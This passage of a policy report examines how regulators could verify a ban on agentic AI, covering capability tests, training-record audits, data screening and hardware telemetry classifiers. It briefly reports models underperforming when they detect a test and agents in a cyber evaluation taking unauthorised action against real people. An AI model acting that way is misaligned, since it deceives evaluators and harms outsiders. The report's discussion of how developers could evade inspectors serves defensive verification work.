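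These caveats matter a good deal to a company that wants to know whether its network is safe, but less for a tool-only rule. A system that works towards a goal for 15 hours without asking for approval, inventing its own methods, is acting as an agent even if the network has a badly configured router.

A different set of tasks could have made the same model look much less alarming. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63 per cent on its easy challenges, 30 per cent on medium ones, 39 per cent on hard ones and zero on the top level, Elite. An inspector who used only Elite challenges would have found no difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which also solved none.

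### What larger budgets and further training add

Testers usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use, partly to save money. In mid-2026 AISI found that raising these caps changes agents' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and how fast the frontier appears to move. Earlier that year, AISI and Irregular concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity.

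AISI's February estimates of cyber time horizons used a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That is about 3 per cent of what GPT-6.2 Astra used in its median run on the Zero Energy range. With the same limit there, the testers would almost certainly have recorded twelve failures instead of twelve successes.

The evidence on further training is weaker. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model's weights). *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that this checkpoint succeeded six times. With ten attempts each, the difference could be due to luck. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten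 before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

A developer might try to keep a general model passive by leaving examples of agents at work out of its training data. The closest evidence on whether this would last comes from open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data. AISI reported in October 2026 that the filtering worked and was selective, but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Protein models are very different from agents, so this result is only a reason to test whether fine-tuning restores a missing ability, and it does not show how often that happens.

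Models may also underperform when they detect a test. AISI has run an exercise comparing ten methods of catching this, but inspectors have no established detection rate.

### Making a negative result stronger

Access to the weights would let an inspector rule out several explanations for a failure. An inspector who can only send requests to the developer's servers depends on the developer for the settings, token limits and safeguards, and can't be sure which model is answering. On ARC-AGI-3, the adapted setup relied on a feature of OpenAI's service that preserves reasoning in a form the tester can't read. With the weights and enough chips, the inspector could keep all the model's reasoning, switch off refusals and let runs continue as long as the model was making progress.

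With the weights, the inspector can also fine-tune the model, which is the most direct test of whether someone could "easily" make it autonomous. The law would have to define "easily" as a fixed amount of resources, such as 1 per cent of the original training compute. For the model in the earlier example, which took 10,000 chips 30 days to train, that would be about seven hours on the whole cluster. The inspector would train the model on traces of successful agents, then repeat the tests with several scaffolds. If the model still failed to act as an agent, that would be evidence that others with similar resources and skill could not make it autonomous either.

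The skill of the testers is harder to specify than the compute they use, but more people can be invited to try. In November 2024, AISI launched a bounty for new evaluations and scaffolds, and published a template for arguing in a safety case that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. A regulator could offer a bounty to anyone who turns a supposedly passive model into a working agent. If the prize were large enough to attract skilled people, a year without a winner would be better evidence that the model cannot act as an agent than 300 runs by one team.

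In this kind of testing, testers try to build the system that the rule forbids, so they need an exemption and a secure place to work. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed the security of its evaluations.

Because no tester finds the best scaffold, the pass mark should be well below the legal limit. The margin also has to cover any improvement in the model before the next test. In February, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of frontier models was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models exceeded the trend. If a licence let a developer update its model freely for six months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.4 at that rate. If a better scaffold might also triple the horizon, the margin has to be a factor of about seven, so a legal limit of eight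 hours would mean a pass mark of little more than one hour. GPT-5's horizon on METR's software tasks was already more than twice that in August 2025. A safe margin would therefore rule out many general models that supporters of a tool-only rule would like to keep as tools.

More frequent tests would allow a narrower margin. A regulator could require a test after every change to the weights and whenever a much better scaffold appears. That works while the developer can still withdraw the model. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the test before release is the last one that can prevent the model's use as an agent, so it needs the widest margin.

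## What would training records reveal?

Training leaves evidence before there is a model to test, because a developer needs code, task collections, logs and saved weights to run it. If a rule forbids agentic reinforcement learning for general models, these records are the most direct evidence of a violation. They also matter under a capability rule like Aguirre's, because a developer that has spent months rewarding a model for finishing long tasks on its own is unlikely to have produced a passive one.

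### One cycle of agentic reinforcement learning

Suppose a developer wants a model to learn to repair software. The cycle begins with a task, such as a faulty booking program and a note that it rejects 29 February. The training software then starts an environment, usually a container, which works like a small, isolated computer and holds the program, its files and a command line.

The model then works through the same loop of actions and results as any agent in a scaffold, perhaps starting with a command to list the files. Each action and its result make up one turn. *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a training system built with Alibaba, gives 30 to 50 turns for typical software repairs and 5 to 30 for purchases on a simulated shopping site. Developers call the record of a whole attempt a trajectory.

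When the model stops or runs out of turns, a reward program scores the attempt. In *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), an open recipe from a team at the Chinese company Kuaishou, the program gives a reward of 1 if the output has the right format and the task is complete, and 0 otherwise. It checks completion by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one, or by running tests on the repaired code.

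The weight update then compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an advantage *A*, calculated from its reward *R*:

*A* = (*R* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If the model tries the booking repair eight times and succeeds twice, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The software changes the weights to make the model's words in the two successes more likely and its words in the six failures less likely. It normally leaves the tool results out of this calculation because the model didn't write them. Developers call this masking them from the loss (the quantity that training reduces). The new weights go back to the machines that generate attempts, and the cycle starts again. Gao and colleagues ran this cycle for a week on more than 3,000 chips to train a model for the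 coding product Qoder.

### The signs, and who else shows them

Each step leaves something for an inspector to look for, but lawful projects leave similar traces.

| Sign | What the inspector would find | Permitted project that also shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes and simulated software | Container images, imitation websites, code that starts thousands of copies | A coding assistant trained on contest problems, with a sandbox to run each answer |
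| Multi-turn trajectories | Logs that alternate between model text and tool results | A mathematics tutor that uses a calculator |
| Rewards computed from the state of an environment | Scripts that examine a database or file system after the last action | A warehouse robot scored on where the boxes end up |
| Tool outputs masked from the loss | A marker on each token that says whether it counts | A chat assistant whose developer masks the users' messages |
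| A growing pool of long tasks | Task collections whose typical length rises from month to month | A theorem prover trained on longer and longer proofs |

Developers often keep such records for their own use. The data pipeline in *SKT* (2026), for example, stores the model and scaffold that produced each trajectory, the outcome of the attempt, and the results of the automatic checks.

The breadth of the training tasks is a better guide to whether a project is lawful than the number of turns each task takes. Gao and colleagues list a simple game about crossing a frozen lake that takes 20 to 100 turns, more than most software repairs, so counting turns would not separate lawful projects from forbidden ones. A narrow agent may need a million tasks, but they will resemble each other. A general agent's pool mixes code repositories, shops, spreadsheets and command lines. Developers of general agents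 have a reason to want this mixture. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, compared 95 sources of tasks and got better overall results from mixing the best four or eight than from using the best one alone.

The absence of these signs is much weaker evidence than their presence. Where the correct sequence of tool calls is already known, *Klear-AgentForge* rewards the model for one correct call at a time. This training needs no live environment, and its records look much like those of ordinary question answering. Missing masks are also weak evidence, since some developers deliberately train models to predict what the environment returns.

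The Kuaishou team also avoided training one model on everything at once, because performance can improve on some tasks while stagnating on others. It trained separate copies for tool use, coding contests and software engineering, then merged them by arithmetic on their weights. A developer could declare three narrow projects and merge the resulting models the same way, without using any data, rollouts or rewards. Inspectors would therefore need a record of every operation that changes the weights, including operations such as merging that aren't usually called training.

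An agent doesn't require reinforcement learning either. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 100,000 traces of another model performing tasks, which raised its average score on seven agent benchmarks from 22.8 to 44.8 per cent. Each of their smaller experiments, which used 10,000 traces and an 8-billion-parameter model, took 160 chip-hours. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples could supply that many chip-hours in under a minute.

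### From weight snapshots to training transcripts

A dishonest developer could hand over records of a different training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to link the records to the chips. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause the chip, copy the part of the model's weights in its memory, and store a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the original changes. The developer would keep a training transcript containing the settings, the data in order of use, and full checkpoints saved during training.

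Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, read the hashes of the weight snapshots, and ask the developer for the training transcript that led to each snapshot. A developer that trained on agent traces but claimed to have trained on translations would have to find translation data that produced exactly the same weights. Shavit thought this would plausibly be very difficult, but left the proof to later work.

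The scheme could support something close to a tool-only rule. Shavit's examples include a limit on the benchmark scores of any model that has had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning for writing code. The staffing also looks manageable. In a world with ten million AI chips, a 90 per cent chance of catching a 10²⁵ FLOP training run within 30 days would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. Shavit estimated that this would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the scheme covers only large training runs, and Shavit explicitly excludes the fine-tuning of existing models.

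*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) then introduced checks on the transcript itself. The developer commits in advance to a random seed, so it can't choose convenient starting weights or data order. A model is also briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on, so the inspector checks that each checkpoint shows this improvement on the batches listed immediately before it. These checks caught every attack known at the time.

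A developer hiding agent training would probably add agent traces to lawful data. Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that the memory check could not reliably detect added data. The model memorizes the declared batches whether or not it also trained on others.

Proof of training has since become a common part of verification plans. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and lists proof of training in several of them, including Aguirre's, as a way to catch false declarations after the fact.

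### Re-running part of the training

Partial re-execution repeats only a sample of the training run, because repeating all of it would double the computation. The inspector splits the run into segments between checkpoints, picks some at random, restores the checkpoint at the start of each, trains on the data listed for that segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, 20 of which (2 per cent) contain undeclared agent training, and the inspector re-runs 100. The chance that the first one drawn is clean is 980/1000. If it is, the chance for the next is 979/999, and so on through 100 draws:

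*P*(all clean) = 980/1000 × 979/999 × … × 881/901 ≈ 0.12

The inspector therefore has about an 88 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the 20. Drawing 138 segments would raise that chance to 95 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the agent training is in the 1,000 segments, under a false record, and not in a separate run the developer never mentioned. It also assumes that the developer could not change the records after learning which segments the inspector would draw. *SciCheck* (2026) deals with this by having the developer publish hashes of its checkpoints first, then choosing segments with a random number that did not exist when the hashes were published, such as the hash of a blockchain's next block. Finally, it assumes that re-running a falsified segment always exposes it. If re-running worked only half the time, the 88 per cent would fall to about 64.

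The 2 per cent figure matters most. In a 10²⁵ FLOP run, one segment is 10²² FLOP, enough to train a 100-billion-parameter model on about 17 billion tokens. Raoof and colleagues' 100,000 traces, even at 32,000 tokens each, would total 3.2 billion tokens, about a fifth of that. A developer could therefore put all its agent training into one segment. An inspector who re-ran 100 segments would then have a 10 per cent chance of picking that one, and would have to re-run 880 to raise the chance back to 88 per cent.

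Even an honest repetition of training may not match the recorded checkpoints exactly, because chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. Any tolerance for these differences leaves a little room for cheating. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, fixed the order of operations and reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Fixing the order and keeping the records made training 13 to 50 per cent slower on the 7-billion-parameter models. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as difficult to deploy in training that developers have optimised for speed.

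Xia and colleagues also planted three falsehoods in a 100-step run and drew ten steps at random. The auditor accepted seven and rejected the eighth, where the developer had logged a weight change of size zero but repeating the step produced one of about 0.085. In another experiment, they directed more checks to steps with unusual logs. This cut the audit time by 49 and 67 per cent when the cheating involved altered learning rates, but added 38 per cent when it involved skipped updates, which left nothing unusual in the log. A developer secretly training on agent traces would also try to keep its logs looking normal, so inspectors should keep drawing most segments at random.

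Liu and Sharma's method records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, and an inspector repeats about 1 per cent of the updates. Tampering with the other updates will usually disturb the fingerprints. On a 2-billion-parameter model, the method added at most 19 per cent to the training time and 11 per cent to the memory use. Nobody has yet shown such results for a frontier model, which may be hundreds of times larger.

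At that scale, re-running even a tenth of a 10²⁵ FLOP run takes 10²⁴ FLOP, or three days on the whole 10,000-chip cluster, and equals the largest training run that MIRI's draft agreement would allow. Storing 1,000 checkpoints of a 100-billion-parameter model also takes more than a petabyte, because each one is roughly 1.2 terabytes, including the extra numbers needed to resume training. Under *SciCheck*, at the end of each pass through the data, the developer can delete the checkpoints that the inspector didn't draw.

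Reinforcement learning is harder to re-run than pretraining because the model produces its own training data as it trains. The developer can't commit to that data in advance, and Shavit saw no obvious way around this. The inspector also has to check the environment. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes how to do this for two small environments by repeating every recorded action from the same starting state and comparing the results and rewards. A match shows that the environment responds as recorded, but not that the program that wrote the log was trustworthy. In large systems, environments also fail (about once every ten cycles in Alibaba's production data), and the machines that generate attempts may be using slightly outdated weights, so the transcript would have to show which version produced each attempt.

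All this also applies to permitted reinforcement learning, such as training a model on mathematics problems, which would be a good place for a developer to hide prohibited training. An independent log would help detect this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway device that captures a cluster's traffic so that it can later be compared with the declared work.

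### Checking the data and the code

If a developer labels its agent traces "customer dialogues" but records everything else correctly, a re-run of the training segment will still match the records perfectly, so someone also has to inspect the data itself.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses several ways to check training data. Inspectors can compare the frequency of words and symbols with what is normal for the declared type of data. They can trace a random sample to its origin, such as a public dataset, an outside supplier, or the program that generated it. They can also have an AI model read the data and report anything suspicious.

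Inspectors need to check the code because a "training" program could ignore its data and load finished weights hidden in the data files. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer split its program into standard parts that calculate the error, work out the direction of the update, and apply the update. The inspector would run each part separately, which leaves few places to hide such a trick. They regard data and code validation as support for other methods, because none of these checks is reliable against someone determined to fool it.

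Random samples are too coarse to rule out agent traces. If inspectors read 300 records from a collection of ten million and find no agent traces, then by the 3/*n* rule used in testing models, up to 1 per cent of the collection could still be agent traces. That is 100,000 records, as many as Raoof and colleagues needed.

Screening all the data is feasible, however. A 10-billion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to read a token, so reading the 17 trillion tokens in the earlier example would take 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 3 per cent of the training compute, and less than re-running a tenth of the training would take. Screening would find even a single segment full of undisguised traces, but it would also raise false alarms, since ordinary web data contain many terminal logs and debugging sessions. With a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, people would have to check 10,000 harmless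 records from a collection of ten million.

Disguised agent traces remain a problem, and so do small amounts of them. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to large-scale computing. They think a rule about 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data could be verified, but a rule about all of it might not be, because a developer could break it with very little compute. A ban on agent traces has the same weakness because it covers all of the data.

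### Inspecting without copying

Developers guard their data recipes closely. Raoof and colleagues point out that the report on DeepSeek V4, a model with public weights, has over 50 pages on the model's design and training but two paragraphs on its data. If developers were asked for a full training transcript, they would worry that a rival could get hold of it.

Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have examined and that is cut off from the outside world. The developer first hands over only hashes of its transcript. Later it brings the data, code and checkpoints to the cluster, where software confirms that they match the hashes, re-runs the chosen segments and applies the agreed tests. The inspector learns only whether the developer passed. Rival states would need chips that neither side suspects of containing a hidden trick, which Scher and Thiergart call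 "a tall order".

Inspectors would also need to keep their screening model secret, because a developer that could study it would learn to write agent traces that get past it. Shavit notes that nuclear inspectors do not disclose all their methods, and suggests that AI inspectors build up a private collection of tests.

Some chips offer a secure enclave, an area that runs agreed code on data that the machine's operator can't read. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that enclaves are better suited to limited checks on a single chip than to whole frontier training runs. Enclaves may still be enough to screen data, because a 10-billion-parameter model fits on one chip and the work divides easily into separate batches.

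Cryptographic proofs would let a developer show, without revealing the data or the weights, that it followed the declared steps. They are still far too slow for this. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, one ten-thousandth as many as the 100-billion-parameter model in the example.

A yes-or-no answer is enough for re-execution, which only checks whether the weights match. It is less useful for judging the data, because someone has to decide whether a simulated office is meant to train a form-filling tool or a general agent. Inspectors could read the flagged records on a screen in a closed room, without phones or notes. The developer would then reveal only the few thousand records that the screening model chose and keep the rest of its training recipe secret.

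## Do tools and agents still come from different training?

Checks on training records work best when training an agent looks different from training a tool. Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe developers adding agent traces as early as mid-training. An inspector's job would be easier if developers trained a general model on text, turned it into an assistant, and then added agent training as a separate last step.

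### Agent traces in mid-training

Youtu-LLM is a small open model from the Chinese company Tencent, with about 2 billion parameters. According to *Youtu-LLM* (2025), its four pretraining stages moved from web pages to science and code, and then to agent work. Agent traces, mostly of programming or of research through repeated web searches, made up about 60 per cent of the last stage.

Developers of much larger models do the same. Meituan, another Chinese company, added agent traces to the mid-training of a 560-billion-parameter model, according to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026). The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published six open models in November 2026. It adds traces as soon as it starts to lengthen the context, rather than in later training, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026). *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, published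 by NVIDIA in October 2026, gives a full recipe, in which agent traces make up 10 per cent of the mid-training data. Changes that programmers proposed to public software projects make up about 41 per cent, whole projects 20 per cent, and repeated pretraining data another 20 per cent.

| Model | Stage with agent traces | Tokens in the stage | Tokens of agent traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Youtu-LLM* | Last stage of pretraining | 340 billion | About 200 billion |
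| *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* | Mid-training | 540 billion | "Moderate-scale" |
| *K2-Horizon*, largest model | Context extension | About 1.9 trillion | 70 billion for coding alone |
| *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, smaller model | Mid-training | 500 billion | 50 billion |

These stages can take little compute. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the last stage of Youtu-LLM's pretraining took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about three days. NVIDIA's smaller model has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion of them on each token, so all 500 billion tokens took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, not counting the extra compute for very long inputs. Both figures are below the 10²² FLOP threshold at which MIRI's draft agreement requires reports, so a developer that began with someone else's public weights might never have to declare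 such training.

Inspectors who could read the data would easily find traces in these amounts if nobody had disguised them. If they drew 300 passages at random from NVIDIA's mixture, weighted by length, about 30 would come from agent traces. Developers also have a reason to keep the masks that mark tool outputs, because removing them to hide the traces might make the model perform worse. In NVIDIA's test with an earlier version of its fine-tuning data, training on the tool outputs as well cut the model's score on software repairs from 37.8 to 27.5 per cent.

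Deciding what counts as an agent trace is harder. About 45 billion of Tencent's 200 billion tokens involve no outside environment, including solutions to mathematics problems laid out as plans, actions and checks. Tencent also used the citations in academic papers and court decisions to construct searches that could have led to them. Meituan turned tutorials and written instructions into conversations with tool calls. If inspectors traced such records to their origin, as Baker and colleagues suggest, they might find only a court decision or a tutorial.

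Training on traces can also show in a model's behavior. In the K2-Horizon team's coding traces, the software project was always in a folder called "/workspace". The model kept looking for that folder when the project was somewhere else, and its pass rate fell by 40 per cent. An inspector who saw a supposed question-answering model do this would have good reason to ask about its training data. The team later varied the folder names, and a developer trying to hide this kind of training would do so from the start.

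### What the traces add

NVIDIA's team measured the effect by comparing three versions of its smaller model: one with no mid-training, one with 100 billion tokens of mid-training without agent traces, and one with 100 billion tokens that included them. All three then had the same fine-tuning, which concentrated on agent work. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can fix real bugs in open-source software, they solved 59.7, 60.5 and 63.5 per cent of the tasks respectively. Including the traces therefore added 3 points, but the team ran each version only once and warns that differences of one or two points may be noise.

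Those scores come from a single scaffold. Averaged over six scaffolds, the three versions solved 48.1, 49.9 and 59.8 per cent, so the traces added about 10 points. This average matters more under a rule like Aguirre's, because a model that works well in many scaffolds takes less effort to turn into an agent.

Tencent's team compared its model with and without the agentic stage and found a similar pattern. The stage raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 12.4 to 17.7 per cent, and on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service with tools, from 12.5 to 15.0. On BFCL v3, which tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right inputs, the score fell from 59.3 to 58.0. Meituan's team reports that its agent traces raised the chance of solving a τ²-Bench task in several attempts.

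In NVIDIA's and Tencent's comparisons, the version without traces in mid-training was already an agent, because the later fine-tuning included examples of agents at work. NVIDIA's model would still have solved 60 per cent of the software tasks under a rule that banned traces only from mid-training.

Ordinary records can teach some of the same skills. In one test, a model must reconstruct a file from its edit history, much as a programming agent has to remember what it has changed. NVIDIA's team trained two models on 10 billion tokens each. The model with no edit histories in its data rebuilt 1.3 per cent of the files exactly, while the model with edit histories as half its data rebuilt 29.8 per cent. Edit histories are records of human work, and a developer would need them to build any good coding tool.

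### Agents without agentic reinforcement learning

NVIDIA's models reached these scores before any reinforcement learning. The larger one, with 120 billion parameters, solved 74.3 per cent of SWE-bench Verified after mid-training and fine-tuning. Youtu-LLM was trained with reinforcement learning, but its team lists only mathematics, coding problems, complex instructions and safety as tasks, with no agent environments. A rule that banned only agentic reinforcement learning would have allowed both NVIDIA's models and Youtu-LLM.

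Other models generated much of the agent data. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produced all 2.3 million of K2-Horizon's coding traces. A worldwide ban on agentic reinforcement learning might slow the development of better models for generating such data, but developers could keep using those whose weights are already public.

It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model can already do. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool and compared the original model with a version fine-tuned on 200 expert traces and a version trained by reinforcement learning on the same 200 questions. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

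Their measure, PASS@(*k*,*T*), is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds when each attempt can use up to *T* rounds of search. If *c* of *n* recorded attempts succeed, the estimate is:

PASS@(*k*,*T*) = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If 4 of 64 attempts succeed, the estimate is 6 per cent for one attempt and 42 per cent for eight. The estimate at a low *k* shows how reliable a model is, and at a high *k* it shows whether the model can solve the problem at all.

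The hardest category had 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first, for example finding the nationality of a film's director. With 64 attempts and five search rounds, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.81, the original 0.77 and the fine-tuned version 0.73. With one attempt, the original scored slightly higher than the model trained by reinforcement learning, 0.363 to 0.335.

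Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gave the agent new capabilities, because it solved five questions that the original model never solved and failed only one that the original model did solve. The evidence is thin. If chance decided which model solved each of those six questions, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22 per cent of the time. A model that fails a question 64 times could still have a true success rate of almost 5 per cent on it, by the 3/*n* rule. The paper's own analysis suggests that training mainly made the model favor strategies it already used some of the time.

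The 77 questions that the original model solved with only a prompt and a search tool probably matter more to an inspector than the four that training added. But that model had already been through instruction tuning, so the result does not show what a model can do after pretraining alone. The study also covers just one small model, which had ten paragraphs to search for each question. Reinforcement learning may help more in tasks with hundreds of steps, where reliability matters far more.

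Fine-tuning on 200 traces made the model worse at these questions, whereas Raoof and colleagues nearly doubled their model's average score with 100,000 traces. A few stray traces in a training set may therefore do little to turn a model into an agent, in which case a regulator could tolerate them.

### Evidence that agents still need agent data

Training a model to use a tool in one field does not necessarily make it a better general agent. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 42,000 mathematics problems. The model could write and run Python code over up to 15 turns, and the reward depended only on the final answer. A week of training on 64 chips raised its score on AIME 2024, a competition for American school students, from 3.3 to 80.6 per cent. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level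 science questions, rose from 42.1 to 60.9, although the reinforcement learning included no science. Its score on BFCL v3, a test of general tool use, fell from 63.1 to 60.8.

This is encouraging for a regulator who wants to permit mathematics tools, because the skill spread to scientific reasoning but not to tool use in general. But the model was already good at calling functions before the reinforcement learning began, because Shang and colleagues had fine-tuned it on 165,000 examples of function calls and tool-based coding. After the reinforcement learning, it still did better on BFCL v3 than DeepSeek-V3, a far larger general model. BFCL v3 is also weak evidence of whether a model can work on one project for hours.

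Strong reasoning doesn't guarantee skill as an agent either. In Tencent's comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3 4B beat Youtu-LLM at mathematics, scoring 73.3 per cent on AIME 2024 against 65.4, but it solved only 5.7 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, against 17.7 for Youtu-LLM. Meituan's team found that a model with no experience of agent work explores inefficiently during reinforcement learning, so the team added traces of such work beforehand.

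These results are consistent with each other if skill as an agent depends mainly on training on examples of agents at work, and less on the stage or method of training. Agents would then still need recognisable data, but inspectors could no longer find it by watching for one kind of training run. Most of these experiments used models of 30 billion parameters or fewer. A frontier model might learn enough from ordinary text, code and reasoning problems to need far fewer such examples, or none.

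### Where a training rule could draw the line

A training rule would have to cover agent data at every stage, including mid-training and fine-tuning. It could still distinguish lawful from unlawful data by the environment, the length of the tasks or the type of reward.

The environment is probably the best of these. A rule could allow calculators and a Python interpreter but forbid training general models in simulated offices, web browsers and whole software projects. Inspectors could recognise such environments fairly easily. The K2-Horizon team, for example, used 38,000 coding environments for reinforcement learning, each with its own sandbox and checking program. The rule would allow rStar2-Agent's mathematics training but forbid much of the training behind K2-Horizon's largest model, for which the team trained separate experts in search, knowledge work and tool use and then merged them.

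Developers could then no longer train a general coding assistant to test its own repairs, a research assistant to follow up references, or an office assistant to fill in a spreadsheet and check the totals. Many people would call these assistants tools, and they are among the most useful ones. Exempting narrow models would allow some of them, but not the coding assistant, which needs broad knowledge to understand what its users want.

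Task length is easier to count. A limit of 15 turns per attempt would allow rStar2-Agent and the search agent, but not typical software repairs, which take 30 to 50 turns according to Gao and colleagues. It would also rule out tools for long mathematical proofs. Developers could get around the limit by teaching a model to put twenty commands in one script, or by dividing the work among several agents. Some already divide work for other reasons. The K2-Horizon team had one agent hand parts of a coding task to others and stored each session as a separate trace, producing about 3,000 traces from 908 tasks. An inspector who counted the turns in each trace would not see how long the whole task was.

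A rule about rewards might forbid scoring a model on its changes to an environment but allow scoring its final answer. This would rule out training on software repairs, where the reward comes from running the project's tests, but allow the training used for the search agent and rStar2-Agent, which were rewarded only for correct answers. A research agent can take hundreds of steps and still finish with one answer, so the rule would block good coding tools without stopping some capable agents.

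A ban on all tools during reinforcement learning would be the simplest to inspect, but it would make some permitted systems more expensive to build. Shang and colleagues cite an earlier model, trained from the same base as theirs but without tools, that scored 45.2 per cent on AIME 2024 after 2,000 training steps. Their model, trained with tools, scored 80.6 per cent after 510 steps, although other differences between the two recipes may explain part of the gap. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons only in text, scored 79.8 per cent, but its 671 billion parameters are about 48 times as many as their model has. Developers could therefore still make excellent mathematics tools under such a ban, but they would probably need much more computing.

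### Would Scientist AI be easier to inspect?

If an AI design needed neither reinforcement learning nor tool use, its developer would have less lawful work in which to hide agent training. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a non-agentic design called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. Its world model would generate theories that could explain the data, and another part would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

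The developer of such a system would not need simulated offices, browser sandboxes or rewards for completed tasks. If inspectors found any of these in the project, the developer could not explain them as ordinary work on a coding assistant. Inspectors could also test whether the system does what the developer declares. Statements that it rates as 70 per cent likely should be true about 70 per cent of the time, and its estimates should not depend on how people plan to use them.

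The training data would be no easier to check. A system that explains the world has to learn from records of people making plans, using software and fixing mistakes, and inspectors would have to look for agent traces among them. Inspectors also can't tell from training records whether a network has developed goals of its own.

The bigger problem is that a good predictor can be turned into an agent. Someone could write a scaffold that lists ten possible actions, queries the system for the one most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out, and repeats with the result. This needs no further training. The 2025 proposal describes a design, not a trained model, so it can't show how well such an agent would work. But if the system knew as much as a frontier model, the agent could be very capable, and under Aguirre's wording the system might count as autonomous. Inspectors would still need to know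 which software can query the system, and whether that software acts on the answers without human approval.

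## Can hardware signals reveal forbidden training?

The code, data and logs that inspectors examine all come from the developer, but chips also leave physical evidence. They draw power, give off heat, fill their memory and exchange data with other chips, in patterns that differ between training and inference. Researchers have built classifiers that can tell the two apart without seeing the model or its data. This technique, called workload classification, can expose a hidden training run. It is much less useful for detecting agentic training, because most of the work in agentic reinforcement learning is inference.

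### How training differs from inference

When a model reads or writes text, it passes each token through the network once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. Training on a token therefore takes roughly three times as much energy as reading it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that a developer can spread this energy use over a longer period but can't avoid it, because the model can't learn without these steps.

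The optimizer update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so the chip's power draw dips briefly each time. When many chips train one model, they also have to combine their results at every step, which causes regular bursts of traffic between them.

No single reading is enough to identify training, because the first phase of inference can keep a chip just as busy with arithmetic. In this phase, called prefill, the model reads the prompt all at once. It then writes the reply one token at a time, which is called decoding. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of work other than training on an H100, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic typical of training. A classifier therefore has to track how the readings change over time.

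### How well the classifiers work

Rahman and Tajdari used telemetry, which measures a chip's activity without showing the data being processed. Nvidia's chips already report nine such signals: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. Reading them once a second does not measurably slow the chip.

The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 for data centres. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest were other work, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier made of 400 decision trees correctly classified 98.2 per cent of 30-second windows from runs it had not seen. It did almost as well with five-second windows.

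Rahman and Tajdari also tested training disguised as something else. Over five rounds, they designed new disguises against the current classifier and then retrained it on them. The retrained classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on. In the more realistic test, which used disguises it had not been trained on, it averaged 92.2 per cent. Its worst results, 43 to 87 per cent, came when the attacker had studied the inner workings of the previous version. They compare this to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier, so inspectors would have to guard it carefully.

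The classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training that used several chips, which is encouraging because frontier developers train on thousands. But the tests covered only single machines with at most eight chips, and the trained models had at most 70 billion parameters.

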